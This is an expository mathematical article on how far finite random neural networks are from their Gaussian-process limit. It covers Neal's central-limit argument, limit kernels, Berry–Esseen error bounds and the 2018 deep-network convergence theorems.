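# How close finite neural networks are to their Gaussian limit

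## Neal's argument that wide random networks are Gaussian

A neural network is a function made of many units, each of which takes a weighted sum of some numbers, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights to fit a set of examples. Before training, the weights are random, so the output at any given input is random too. In the mid-1990s Radford Neal, then at the University of Toronto, argued that for a network with a single layer of units between input and output, the distribution of this output approaches a Gaussian (the bell curve) as the layer grows without bound. Later work extended the result to networks with many layers. Neal's argument does not quantify how far a finite network of a given size is from the limit. Most theorems that quantify this distance date from 2021 or later.

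### A network with random weights

In a fully connected network every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, defines it by a recursion. The input $x$ is a list of $n_0$ numbers, there are $L$ hidden layers with widths (numbers of units) $n_1,\dots,n_L$, and

$$z^{(1)} = W^{(1)}x + b^{(1)}, \qquad z^{(\ell)} = W^{(\ell)}\sigma(z^{(\ell-1)}) + b^{(\ell)} \quad \text{for } \ell = 2,\dots,L+1.$$

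Each $W^{(\ell)}$ is a matrix of weights, and each $b^{(\ell)}$ is a vector of constants called biases. The activation function $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately. A common choice is the ReLU, $\max(0,t)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is $z^{(L+1)}$. The depth is $L$, the number of hidden layers, so a network of depth 1 has two weight matrices.

We draw every weight independently with mean 0 and variance $C_W/n_{\ell-1}$, where $n_{\ell-1}$ is the width of the previous layer, and every bias from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $C_b$. The constants $C_W$ and $C_b$ stay fixed as the widths grow. Scaling the weight variance by one over the width goes back to Neal, and *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito, 2026) still starts from it.

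A nontrivial limit requires a weight variance proportional to $1/n$. A unit with $n$ inputs sums $n$ products of a weight and an activation, and the variances of these products add because the weights are independent with mean zero. If every weight had variance 1, the sum at width 1,000 would have 1,000 times the variance of one product, and the next layer would multiply the variance by 1,000 again. With the activation $\sqrt2\max(0,t)$, three hidden layers would turn a variance of 1 into a billion. With weights of variance $1/n^2$, each layer would instead divide the variance by 1,000, and the output would be practically zero after three layers. When the weight variance is $C_W/n$, the constant $C_W$ determines how the variance changes, more slowly, with depth. With the same activation and no biases, $C_W=1$ keeps the average variance at 1 through any number of layers, while $C_W=1.1$ multiplies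 it by about 117 over fifty layers.

### One hidden layer

Neal's argument rests on the central limit theorem. Let $X_1, X_2, \dots$ be independent random numbers with the same distribution, which has mean 0 and finite variance $v$. As $n$ grows, the distribution of $(X_1+\dots+X_n)/\sqrt n$ approaches a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $v$, whatever the shape of that shared distribution. The same holds for random vectors, with a covariance matrix in place of $v$ and a multivariate Gaussian as the limit.

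Now take a network with one hidden layer of width $n$ and a single output, the case that Neal (1996), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, treated. Write $u_j$ and $a_j$ for the incoming weights and the bias of hidden unit $j$, and write its outgoing weight as $\sqrt{C_W/n}\;\xi_j$, where $\xi_j$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The output is

$$f(x) = b + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \sqrt{C_W}\;\xi_j\,\sigma(u_j\cdot x + a_j).$$

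For a fixed input $x$, the sum has one term per hidden unit. Each unit has its own incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight, so the terms are independent. They all have the same distribution because the weights are drawn the same way for every unit. Their mean is zero because $\xi_j$ has mean zero and is independent of the rest of the term. If their variance is finite, the sum tends to a Gaussian by the central limit theorem. The bias $b$ is Gaussian and independent of the sum, so adding it leaves a Gaussian.

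Finite variance is an easy condition to meet. In a talk revisiting the argument, *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Neal (2022) notes that the condition holds for bounded activations such as tanh, and for other common activations when the input weights and biases are Gaussian. The ReLU is one example, because its output never exceeds its input in absolute value and a Gaussian input has finite variance.

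Neal's argument relies on the input $x$ being fixed. All the hidden units receive the same $x$, and they are still independent because $x$ is not random. The units in a second hidden layer also share their inputs, but those inputs are the random outputs of the first layer, so the units are not independent and deep networks need a longer proof.

The network applies the same weights to every input, so its outputs $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ at two inputs $x$ and $x'$ depend on each other. Neal treats the pair as one random vector. Hidden unit $j$ contributes a vector with two entries, its term at $x$ and its term at $x'$. The entries depend on each other, but the vectors of different units are independent and have the same distribution, so by the vector form of the central limit theorem the pair is jointly Gaussian in the infinite-width limit. The same argument works for any finite number of inputs,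 so the network converges to a Gaussian process, which is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.

Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) point out in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* that results about finitely many inputs do not settle properties such as continuity, which involve uncountably many inputs at once. This gap rarely matters in practice. Hanin closes it by proving convergence in the space of continuous functions on any closed and bounded set of inputs.

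Hanin's proof also looks at the sum from another side, which is more useful for finite networks. Let the outgoing weights be Gaussian and freeze the hidden layer. The output is then a weighted sum of Gaussians with fixed coefficients, so it is exactly Gaussian at any width, with variance

$$C_b + \frac{C_W}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sigma(u_j\cdot x+a_j)^2.$$

This conditional variance changes from one draw of the hidden layer to the next. Over many draws, the output of a finite network is therefore a mixture of Gaussians with slightly different variances, which is not a Gaussian. As $n$ grows, the average over units converges to its mean by the law of large numbers, and the mixture becomes a single Gaussian. Two outputs of one network are uncorrelated at any width but independent only in the limit, because they share the hidden layer, and when the conditional variance is large for one it is large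 for both.

The limit need not be Gaussian if any one of the hypotheses is dropped. Neal considered outgoing weights with a Cauchy distribution, which has no finite variance. If their width parameter is proportional to $1/n$, instead of a standard deviation proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, a limit still exists, but it is not Gaussian. A few individual units keep large weights however many units there are, whereas in the Gaussian limit every unit becomes negligible. Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, drops independence by giving all the outgoing weights a common random variance. Increasing the width does not average out this shared factor, so the theorem no longer applies. Hanin observes that if the bias $b$ has a fixed non-Gaussian distribution, the output stays non-Gaussian at infinite width, because the bias is never averaged.

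### The limit kernel

A Gaussian process with mean zero is completely determined by its covariance function, which for a random network at infinite width is the limit kernel. To find it, multiply out $f(x)f(x')$ and take the average. Products of terms from two different hidden units vanish, since their outgoing weights are independent with mean zero. What remains is $n$ equal contributions, each with a factor $C_W/n$, plus the bias:

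$$K(x,x') = C_b + C_W\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(z)\,\sigma(z')\big].$$

With Gaussian input weights, $z$ and $z'$ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Their covariance is $C_b + C_W\,x\cdot x'/n_0$, and setting $x'=x$ or $x=x'$ gives the two variances. If the input weights have some other distribution, the limit is still Gaussian, but the kernel changes because $z$ is a sum over a fixed number $n_0$ of inputs and so does not become Gaussian.

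The width cancels, so with one hidden layer the covariance equals the limit kernel at every width. *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory* (2020) derives this explicitly for the ReLU. A network with three hidden units has the same mean and covariances as one with three million. A finite network of this kind differs from its limit only in the higher moments, so comparing variances cannot reveal the difference.

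The ReLU gives a kernel that one can compute by hand. Take $\sigma(t)=\sqrt2\max(0,t)$, no biases and $C_W=1$, and let $x$ be a unit input, meaning $|x|^2/n_0=1$. (Some papers give the input weights variance 1 and use inputs of length 1, which comes to the same.) Then $z$ is a standard Gaussian, and

$$K(x,x) = \mathbb{E}\big[2\max(0,z)^2\big] = 2\cdot\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[z^2] = 1,$$

because $z$ is positive half the time and $z^2$ has the same distribution on either side of zero. That is the reason for the $\sqrt2$. The plain ReLU throws away half of the second moment at each layer, and the factor restores it, so that the variance entering the next layer is 1 again.

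For two unit inputs at an angle $\theta$ the average also has a closed form, which Cho and Saul published in 2009:

$$K(x,x') = \frac{1}{\pi}\big(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big).$$

This equals 1 at $\theta=0$, about 0.61 at 60 degrees, and $1/\pi$, or about 0.32, at 90 degrees. It is 0 for opposite inputs, because a unit that is active at $x$ is inactive at $-x$, so the product of its two outputs is always zero.

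Neal's 1990s result, which Williams called "an existence proof", showed that there is a Gaussian process but did not give the covariance formula needed to use it. Williams derived the formula for two activations. One is the error function, an S-shaped curve close to tanh. When this activation runs from $-1$ to $1$ and $C_W=1$, long inputs at an angle $\theta$ have covariance close to $1-2\theta/\pi$. Opposite inputs then have covariance near $-1$, whereas the ReLU gives 0. The activation also affects how rough the random functions are. According to Neal, a smooth activation gives nearby inputs a correlation of roughly $1-|x-x'|^2$, which makes the functions smooth, while a step function gives roughly $1-|x-x'|$, which makes them look locally like Brownian motion.

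### Why anyone wanted an infinite network

Neal came to the question from Bayesian statistics, in which one puts a probability distribution (the prior) on possible models before seeing any data and then updates it on the data. A network with a handful of units is seldom a believable model, since few real functions are sums of a few tanh curves, but a network with enough units can approximate any function. Anyone who fits a single best set of weights still has a reason to keep the network small, which is to avoid overfitting. A Bayesian does not have this reason, because they average over all settings of the weights in proportion to their probability given the data. The natural model is then the infinite network, provided that the prior over weights becomes a sensible prior over functions. The Gaussian limit identifies this prior over functions.

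It also makes the computation exact. Suppose there are $m$ training examples with observed outputs $t$, each with Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$. Williams's predictions at a new input $x_*$ follow from standard Gaussian algebra:

$$\text{mean} = k^\top(\mathbf K+s^2I)^{-1}t, \qquad \text{variance} = K(x_*,x_*) - k^\top(\mathbf K+s^2I)^{-1}k.$$

The matrix $\mathbf K$ holds the kernel between training inputs, and the vector $k$ holds the kernel between $x_*$ and each of them. The prediction doesn't involve the weights, and the computation grows as $m^3$. With the ReLU kernel above, one training example with output 1, noise variance 0.1 and a new input at a right angle to it, the prediction is $0.318/1.1\approx0.29$ with variance about 0.91. The alternative for a finite network is to sample weights from the posterior by simulation, which is slow. Neal reported in 2022 that 500 iterations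 for a network of 239,370 parameters, on 45,000 small images, took eleven days on one graphics processor.

The Gaussian limit is also useful outside Bayesian inference. Nearly all training methods are forms of gradient descent from random initial weights, so the distribution of a random network describes the starting point of training. Hanin gives this as the main practical motive. A fully specified Gaussian process is much easier to analyse than a composition of random matrices and nonlinear functions.

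Both uses replace a finite network with its limit, so it matters how many hidden units the network needs for the replacement to be accurate. In a small test, Williams compared finite networks with one input and an error-function activation to the matching Gaussian process, using data drawn from that process. It took on the order of hundreds of hidden units for the two to predict equally well, although ten seemed to be enough for some samples.

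### Ways to say how close

A claim that a distribution is nearly Gaussian needs a meaning of "nearly", and the literature uses several.

The central limit theorem gives convergence in distribution, which means that for every number $t$, the probability that the finite sum is at most $t$ approaches the probability under the limit. Equivalently, averages of bounded continuous functions approach their limiting values. For example, if we toss a fair coin 100 times and divide the number of heads minus the number of tails by 10, the result is at most 0 with probability 0.540, against 0.5 for the Gaussian. With 10,000 tosses and a divisor of 100, the probability is 0.504. Convergence in distribution guarantees that such gaps shrink to zero, but not at any particular rate.

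Cumulants are combinations of moments that add when independent variables are summed. The first two are the mean and the variance. For a variable with mean zero, the third is $\mathbb E[X^3]$ and the fourth is $\mathbb E[X^4]-3\,\mathbb E[X^2]^2$. All cumulants of a Gaussian from the third on are zero. Dividing the fourth cumulant by the squared variance gives the excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and positive for a distribution with heavier tails. One fair coin toss, scored as $\pm1$, has excess kurtosis $1-3=-2$. For the sum of 100 independent tosses, the fourth cumulants add to $-200$ and the variances to 100, so the excess kurtosis is $-200/100^2=-0.02$.

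By contrast, a mixture of zero-mean Gaussians with different variances has positive excess kurtosis. If the variance is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the average variance is 1, the fourth moment is $3\times1.25=3.75$, and the excess kurtosis is 0.75. The output of a random network with Gaussian outgoing weights is such a mixture, so its excess kurtosis is positive at every finite width. Zero excess kurtosis does not prove that a distribution is Gaussian. A variable that equals 0 with probability 2/3 and $\pm\sqrt3$ with probability 1/6 each also has zero excess kurtosis.

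Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it runs from 0 to 1. For two Gaussians with variance 1 and means 0 and 0.1, it is about 0.04. Convergence in distribution does not guarantee that this distance goes to 0. The scaled total of 100 coin tosses is always a multiple of 0.2, but a Gaussian variable has probability 0 of being one, so the distance between the two distributions is 1. It remains 1 for any number of tosses, even though the totals converge in distribution to the Gaussian. The same can happen with smooth densities. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives the example of the density $1+\sin(2\pi nx)$ on the interval from 0 to 1, which converges in distribution to the uniform distribution as $n$ grows but stays at a total variation distance of about 0.32 from it for every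 $n$.

Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. For the two Gaussians with means 0 and 0.1, it is 0.1. For the 100 tosses, it is about 0.05, because spreading each lump of probability slightly is enough to fill in the bell curve. Unlike total variation distance, it depends on the units, so multiplying both Gaussians by ten raises the Wasserstein distance to 1 but leaves the total variation distance at 0.04.

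Conversely, the total variation distance can be small when the Wasserstein distance is not. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, cite a variable that equals $n$ with probability $1/n$ and is otherwise 0. Its Wasserstein distance from the constant 0 is 1 for every $n$. At $n=1{,}000$, for example, a thousandth of the mass has to move a distance of a thousand, but the total variation distance is only 0.001. The 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the square root of the average squared distance moved, gives more weight to long moves. In this example it is about 32 at $n=1{,}000$ and grows without bound as $n$ increases.

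## Why convergence in distribution gives no rate

Neal's argument ends with convergence in distribution. To see what that gives, take a network with one hidden layer of width $n$ whose output $f(x)$ at a fixed input approaches a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and write $\Phi(t)$ for the probability that this Gaussian is at most $t$. The conclusion is that for every tolerance $\varepsilon>0$ there is a width $N$ such that

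$$\big|P(f(x)\le t)-\Phi(t)\big|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } t \text{ and every } n\ge N.$$

The largest of these gaps over all $t$ is the Kolmogorov distance, which is convenient here because the classical theorems use it. The theorem guarantees that $N$ exists but gives no formula for it. With a tolerance of 0.01, $N$ could be 50 or 50 billion. Statisticians have the same problem with sample size in place of width, and *The Practical Scope of the Central Limit Theorem* (Draper and Guo, 2021) starts from this difficulty in applying the limit.

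### One network, many sequences

A limit is a property of an infinite sequence, and a single network belongs to many sequences. For example, a network with three hidden layers of 512 units each is the 512th member of the sequence in which every layer has $n$ units, and the first member of the sequence in which layer $\ell$ has $512\,n^\ell$ units. The limit theorem that Matthews and colleagues proved covers both sequences. The network's distance from Gaussian is the same in both, so its position in a sequence cannot determine that distance.

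Changing finitely many members of a sequence also does not change its limit. Suppose we replace every network narrower than ten billion units with one that always outputs 42. The sequence still converges to the same Gaussian process, because the $N$ in the definition of the limit can be larger than ten billion. Geyer (2012), in *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT*, uses this example for statistical estimators. He takes the point from the statistician Lucien Le Cam, who wrote in 1986 that limit theorems are "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n".

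One could object that nobody builds such a sequence. A real family of networks follows one recipe at every width, and the hypotheses of the central limit theorem (independent terms, one common distribution, finite variance) hold at width 512 just as they do at width ten billion. Those hypotheses also constrain a finite network, for instance by making its covariance equal to the limit kernel. So perhaps they also force it to be reasonably close to Gaussian by width 512, even though the theorem's conclusion doesn't.

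They don't, and a network with one hidden layer is enough to show it.

### A layer whose units rarely fire

Suppose a network has one hidden layer with Gaussian weights, no biases, $C_W=1$ and a unit input, so the input $z$ to each hidden unit is a standard Gaussian. The activation is a step function. A unit fires, with output $1/\sqrt p$, if $z$ exceeds a threshold, and outputs 0 otherwise. We choose the threshold so that a unit fires with probability $p$. For $p=0.0001$, the threshold is about 3.7 and the step height is 100.

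The average of $\sigma(z)^2$ is $p\cdot(1/p)=1$, so the output has variance exactly 1 at every width. Whatever the value of $p$, the limit at this input is the same standard Gaussian. (The covariance between outputs at two different inputs does depend on $p$.)

The excess kurtosis depends on $p$ at every finite width. The output is the sum of $n$ independent terms $\xi_j\sigma(z_j)$, divided by $\sqrt n$, and the fourth moment of one term is

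$$\mathbb E[\xi^4]\;\mathbb E[\sigma(z)^4]=3\cdot p\cdot\frac1{p^2}=\frac3p .$$

Its fourth cumulant is therefore $3/p-3$. Cumulants add over independent terms, and dividing the sum by $\sqrt n$ divides the fourth cumulant by $n^2$, so

$$\text{excess kurtosis}=\frac{n\,(3/p-3)}{n^2}=\frac3n\Big(\frac1p-1\Big).$$

With $p=0.0001$ and $n=1{,}000$, the excess kurtosis is about 30. On average 0.1 units fire, and in about 90% of networks no unit fires, so the output is exactly 0. In most of the others, a single unit fires and the output has a standard deviation of about 3.2. The variance over all networks is still 1, but the probability that the output is at most 0 is 0.95, compared with 0.5 for the Gaussian. At a width of one million, about 100 units fire, the excess kurtosis is about 0.03, and the Kolmogorov distance is about 0.0007.

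The ReLU with its factor $\sqrt2$ has $\mathbb E[\sigma(z)^4]=6$, which gives an excess kurtosis of $15/n$. By this measure, a ReLU layer of 512 units is about as close to Gaussian as a rare-firing layer of a million units.

A million units is enough only for that value of $p$. With $p=10^{-8}$, 99% of networks with a million units output 0. For any width, there is a $p$ small enough that nearly every network outputs 0, and then the Kolmogorov distance is close to 1/2. So no bound that depends on the width alone can hold for every activation that satisfies Neal's hypotheses. The conditions in the theorem of Matthews and colleagues do not exclude the example either. They require a continuous activation with $|\sigma(u)|\le c+m|u|$ for some constants $c$ and $m$, and a steep ramp in place of the step satisfies both.

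### The Berry–Esseen theorem

Probability theory has had a finite-$n$ version of the central limit theorem since the 1940s, when Andrew Berry and Carl-Gustav Esseen found it independently. Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be independent with the same distribution, mean 0, variance 1 and finite third absolute moment $\beta=\mathbb E|X_1|^3$. Then for every $n$,

$$\sup_t\left|P\Big(\frac{X_1+\dots+X_n}{\sqrt n}\le t\Big)-\Phi(t)\right|\le\frac{C\beta}{\sqrt n},$$

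where $C$ is a single number that works for all distributions. The inequality holds from $n=1$ on, so there is no unspecified $N$. The price is $\beta$, which one has to compute for the distribution at hand.

In 1942 Esseen proved the Berry–Esseen inequality with a constant of 7.5. In 1956 he proved that no constant below about 0.4097 can work, because certain skewed two-valued variables require constants arbitrarily close to that value as $n$ grows. Shevtsova (2011) lowered the proven constant to 0.4748 in *On the absolute constants in the Berry–Esseen type inequalities*. She later lowered it to 0.469, the best value known in 2018 according to *On a bound of the absolute constant in the Berry–Esseen inequality* (2018). In September 2026, He and Cheng still relied on 0.469 as the constant valid for every $n$ in *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True*.

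For coin tosses the inequality is nearly sharp. One toss scored as $\pm1$ has $\beta=1$, so the bound for 100 tosses is 0.047, and the true gap at 0 is 0.040.

Without the condition on the third moment, convergence can be arbitrarily slow. Suppose an activation has infinitely many steps, each higher and rarer than the one before, and step $k$ contributes a share $2^{-k}$ of the output variance. Suppose also that the firing probabilities of all steps from the fourth on add up to less than $10^{-12}$. A network with a million units then has less than one chance in a million of containing a unit on any of those steps. Almost every network of that width therefore lacks the eighth of the variance that those steps contribute, and the Kolmogorov distance is about 0.016. By making the later steps rarer still, we can keep the distance near 0.008 up to any width we like, then near 0.004 up to a much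 larger one, and so on. This gives one fixed activation, with variance 1, that converges more slowly than any rate chosen in advance. *The Berry–Esseen estimate in the Boolean central limit theorem* (2026) proves the analogous statement in a variant of probability theory with a different rule for independence. There too, the slow distributions have infinite moments of every order above two.

The condition $|\sigma(u)|\le c+m|u|$ does exclude this staircase. With Gaussian weights it makes every moment of $\sigma(z)$ finite, so the Berry–Esseen theorem applies to any network with one hidden layer and such an activation. But $\beta$ can still be as large as one likes. In the rare-firing network,

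$$\beta=\mathbb E|\xi|^3\;\mathbb E[\sigma(z)^3]=1.596\cdot p\cdot p^{-3/2}=\frac{1.596}{\sqrt p},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{0.469\,\beta}{\sqrt n}\approx\frac{0.75}{\sqrt{np}} .$$

The bound depends on the width $n$ only through $np$, the expected number of firing units. The output is symmetric about 0, so its Kolmogorov distance from the Gaussian cannot exceed 1/2, and the bound is informative only when it is below 1/2. This requires $np>2.24$, or a width of about 22,400 when $p=0.0001$. Guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.01 takes 56 million units at the same $p$. Shevtsova's paper also gives the bound $0.3328(\beta+0.429)/\sqrt n$, which is tighter when $\beta$ is large. It lowers the two widths to about 11,300 and 28 million.

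For $p=0.0001$ the bound and the actual distance compare as follows.

| Width | Expected firing units | Networks in which none fires | Excess kurtosis | Kolmogorov distance | Bound with constant 0.469 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 30 | 0.45 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 3 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 0.3 | 0.007 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | practically none | 0.03 | 0.0007 | 0.075 |

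At a million units the bound is about a hundred times too large. The theorem has to hold for every distribution with a given $\beta$, including skewed ones, for which the error does shrink like $1/\sqrt n$. Draper and Guo give an example with skewness about 5, where the Gaussian approximation to a sample mean is off by almost 0.05 with 50 draws and more than 0.03 with 100. In a random network with Gaussian outgoing weights, each term is symmetric about zero, so its skewness is zero, the $1/\sqrt n$ term vanishes, and the error eventually shrinks like $1/n$.

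For the ReLU layer of 512 units, $\beta$ is about 3.6, and Shevtsova's second inequality puts the Kolmogorov distance at one input below 0.06. The true distance is about 0.0007, so the bound is loose, but the limit theorem gives no bound at all for a network of this width. The bound does not extend to a second hidden layer, where the terms of the sum are no longer independent.

### Limits, rates and explicit error bounds

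People often confuse three kinds of statement about the distance between a finite network and its Gaussian limit. A *limit* means that the distance tends to 0. A *rate with an unknown constant* means that the distance is at most $C/n$, or $C/\sqrt n$, for some $C$ that does not depend on $n$. An *explicit error bound* is an inequality in which we can compute every constant for a given network. Mathematicians usually write the rate as $O(1/n)$, which omits the value of $C$ and so gives no numerical bound for a given network.

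Both the ReLU layer and the rare-firing layer with $p=0.0001$ satisfy a bound of the form $C/n$. For the ReLU layer, $C$ is about 0.34 at large widths. For the rare-firing layer, $C$ must be at least 1,840, as the row for width 10,000 shows ($0.184\times10{,}000$). At width 1,000, the first constant gives a bound of about 0.0003. The second gives 1.84, which is uninformative because a Kolmogorov distance never exceeds 1. Someone who knows only that the distance is $O(1/n)$ can't tell which case they have. The rate does imply that, within the same family, ten times the width gives a tenth of the bound, but that doesn't help if the starting value is unknown.

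In principle, one can measure the constant by estimating the distance at two small widths and extrapolating, but this can give the wrong answer. In the rare-firing layer, the distance falls by a factor of about 2.5 as the width grows from 1,000 to 10,000 units. Continuing that trend predicts a distance of 0.03 at a million units, over forty times the true value, because the $1/n$ behaviour begins only once a fair number of units fire. For the staircase activation, extrapolation would instead underestimate the distance, which can fall quickly at first and then stall.

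An explicit bound can also be useless. The bound of 2.4 in the first row of the table is explicit but larger than the trivial bound. In a more extreme case, He and Cheng proved that Esseen's 0.4097, the smallest possible constant, is valid for every distribution once $n$ is at least $2\lceil\exp(10^{17})\rceil$, a number with some 43 quadrillion digits. They did not try to optimise this threshold, and the proof is of interest for other reasons, but no one will ever compute a sum of that many random variables. A bound is useful for a particular network only if it is smaller than the trivial one once the numbers are filled in. Checking this for the bounds on neural networks is a separate calculation.

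### Limits as guides, simulation as a check

Limit theorems are still useful, and Le Cam thought so too. He let $n$ tend to infinity in his own book because the error bounds he could get were mostly too crude for practical use. He asked readers to treat the limits as suggestions to check on the case at hand, and Geyer similarly calls asymptotics "only a heuristic".

The limit argument for random networks is often a useful guide to finite ones. It correctly identifies the mechanism, which is the averaging of many small independent contributions, and it gives the right scaling of the weights and the Gaussian with which to compare a finite network. In the rare-firing example, the mechanism also suggests counting the units that contribute, on average $np$, rather than all $n$ units. A layer's output is nearly Gaussian if 100 units fire on average, but not if 0.1 do, whatever the layer's width.

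Random networks are easy to check by simulation because they need no training. If you draw 2,000 rare-firing networks of width 1,000, about 1,800 of the outputs will be exactly 0, so their distribution is clearly not Gaussian. Matthews and colleagues checked ReLU networks by passing ten random inputs in four dimensions through 2,000 random networks and comparing the outputs with 2,000 draws from the limiting Gaussian process. They repeated each experiment 20 times. They measured the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between the two samples' averages of any function in a fixed class of test functions. For comparison, they included the discrepancy between two Gaussian processes that differ by a factor of two in how quickly they vary with the input. At each depth the discrepancy shrank as the layers grew wider, and it shrank more slowly in deeper networks. Their theorem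 guaranteed that the discrepancy would shrink with width, but it implied nothing about how depth affects the speed, which they observed only in simulation.

Sampling error limits how small a gap simulation can detect, though. With 2,000 draws, the estimate of a probability near one half has a standard error of about 0.011. Detecting the gap of 0.0007 for a ReLU layer of 512 units would take around a million draws. A gap that small is harmless for most purposes, but simulation can also miss rare events that have large effects. Suppose we add to the activation of the ReLU network at width 1,000 a tall, narrow spike that fires with probability $10^{-9}$ per unit and carries 1% of the output variance. One network in a million contains a firing spike, and its output is then of order 100 instead of order 1. A simulation of 2,000 networks will miss this 99.8% of the time and show an excess kurtosis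 close to 0, whereas the true value is about 300. The total variation distance from the limit is still below 0.01, but the 2-Wasserstein distance, which weights long moves heavily, is about 0.1.

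## The 2018 theorems for deep networks and their conditions on layer widths

Unlike a network with one hidden layer, a deep network has several widths to send to infinity. A limit theorem therefore has to specify how they grow relative to one another, and the limit could in principle depend on this. In 2018, two papers at the same machine-learning conference obtained the same Gaussian process limit, one by sending the widths to infinity one at a time and the other by letting them all grow together.

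### Where Neal's argument stops

Take a network with two hidden layers of widths $n_1$ and $n_2$, Gaussian weights and one output. The output is a sum over the units of the second hidden layer,

$$f(x)=b+\frac1{\sqrt{n_2}}\sum_{j=1}^{n_2}\sqrt{C_W}\;\xi_j\,\sigma\big(z^{(2)}_j\big),$$

and the central limit theorem needs the terms to be independent. They are not, because every $z^{(2)}_j$ is a weighted sum of the same $n_1$ random numbers. Each $z^{(2)}_j$ is distributed like the output of a network with one hidden layer, and all of them share one conditional variance, $V_1$. They are therefore uncorrelated but dependent. Hanin points out that Neal himself slipped here. Neal's thesis states that two outputs of one network are independent because the weights going into them are, which is true only at infinite width.

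For the ReLU network of the earlier examples ($\sigma(t)=\sqrt2\max(0,t)$, $C_W=1$, no biases, a unit input), $V_1$ is the average of $n_1$ independent squared activations, each with mean 1 and variance 5, so $V_1$ has variance $5/n_1$. The squares of two second-layer inputs then have correlation $5/(2n_1+15)$, which is 0.14 if the first layer has 10 units and 0.0025 if it has 1,000.

The $z^{(2)}_j$ are not exactly Gaussian either, since each has an excess kurtosis of $15/n_1$. Matthews and colleagues state a lemma, which they credit to Hazan and Jaakkola, that if the inputs to one layer are exactly Gaussian and independent across units, the inputs to the next layer become Gaussian as the first of these layers grows. They warn that the lemma does not prove the theorem, because the speed at which one layer approaches its limit might affect the distribution in later layers.

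A made-up example shows how that could happen. Suppose the $n_2$ terms of a sum have mean 0 and variance 1, and any two of them have correlation $1/n_1$. After division by $\sqrt{n_2}$, the sum has variance

$$1+\frac{n_2-1}{n_1}.$$

If $n_1$ goes to infinity before $n_2$, the variance is 1. If the two stay equal as they grow, it is 2. If $n_2=n_1^2$, it grows without bound. The correlation vanishes in all three cases, so that alone does not determine the variance. A proof for deep networks has to rule out this dependence on how the widths grow.

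### Letting the layers become infinite one at a time

Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, avoid the difficulty by taking the widths to infinity one layer at a time, starting from the input. First $n_1$ goes to infinity while the later layers keep their sizes. The variance $V_1$ then converges to its mean, so the $n_2$ inputs to the second hidden layer become exactly Gaussian and independent of one another. Neal's argument for the first hidden layer now applies to the second, so $n_2$ can go to infinity next, and the same step repeats up to $n_L$.

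This gives the limit kernel layer by layer. Write $K^{(\ell)}$ for the covariance of the inputs to layer $\ell$, starting from $K^{(1)}(x,x')=C_b+C_W\,x\cdot x'/n_0$. Then

$$K^{(\ell+1)}(x,x')=C_b+C_W\,\mathbb E\big[\sigma(z)\,\sigma(z')\big],$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariances given by $K^{(\ell)}$. The limit kernel of the network is $K^{(L+1)}$. For the ReLU network, two unit inputs at a right angle have output covariance 0.32 with one hidden layer, 0.49 with two and 0.60 with three, while the variance stays at 1.

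Cho and Saul had published this recursion for the ReLU in 2009 as a way to imitate a large multilayer network. Matthews and colleagues observe that the formula was correct but the argument for it was flawed. Cho and Saul composed a feature map with itself, but its output can have infinitely many coordinates, so it cannot serve as the map's input.

The sequential limit describes a network whose first hidden layer is infinitely wider than its second, which is infinitely wider than its third. For finite networks it implies only that, for each $n_2$ and any tolerance, some $n_1$ is large enough to bring the first layer's effect below that tolerance. It does not cover the ordinary case in which all layers have the same width and grow together. Bracale, Favaro and colleagues (2021), in *Large-Width Functional Asymptotics for Deep Gaussian Neural Networks*, call joint growth "certainly more realistic",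 because the purpose of the limit is to approximate a very wide network. Hanin finds the sequential limit somewhat unnatural and objects that it removes the fluctuations in conditional covariance needed to study finite networks, because the covariance passed to each layer has already become constant by the time that layer grows.

### Letting all layers grow together

Matthews and colleagues take a sequence of networks of the same depth, indexed by $n$. A *width function* $h_\ell$ gives the size of hidden layer $\ell$ in the $n$th network. Their theorem has these hypotheses:

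- The depth $L$ is any fixed number, and each width function is strictly increasing.
- The weights and biases are independent Gaussians, with weight variances proportional to one over the width of the layer they read from.
- The activation is continuous and satisfies $|\sigma(u)|\le c+m|u|$ for some constants $c$ and $m$.

Under these conditions, the output on any countable set of inputs, such as all points with rational coordinates, converges in distribution to the Gaussian process with mean zero and the limit kernel above.

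The width functions can differ by any amount. With $h_\ell(n)=n^\ell$, for instance, the tenth network has 10 units in its first hidden layer, 100 in its second and 1,000 in its third. As $n$ grows, the ratio of each layer's width to the previous layer's goes to infinity, whereas in the sequential limit it goes to zero. The networks still converge to the same Gaussian process.

The linear bound on the activation prevents it from creating heavy tails. The ReLU, the sigmoid and most other common activations satisfy the bound, but an exponential does not. Matthews and colleagues also construct an activation that turns a standard Gaussian input into a Cauchy variable, which has no mean, so no limit of this kind exists for that activation. The linear bound is stronger than necessary. Bracale and colleagues give a different proof, for layers of equal width, that needs only $|\sigma(u)|\le a+b|u|^m$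 for some power $m$, so it also covers activations such as $u^3$.

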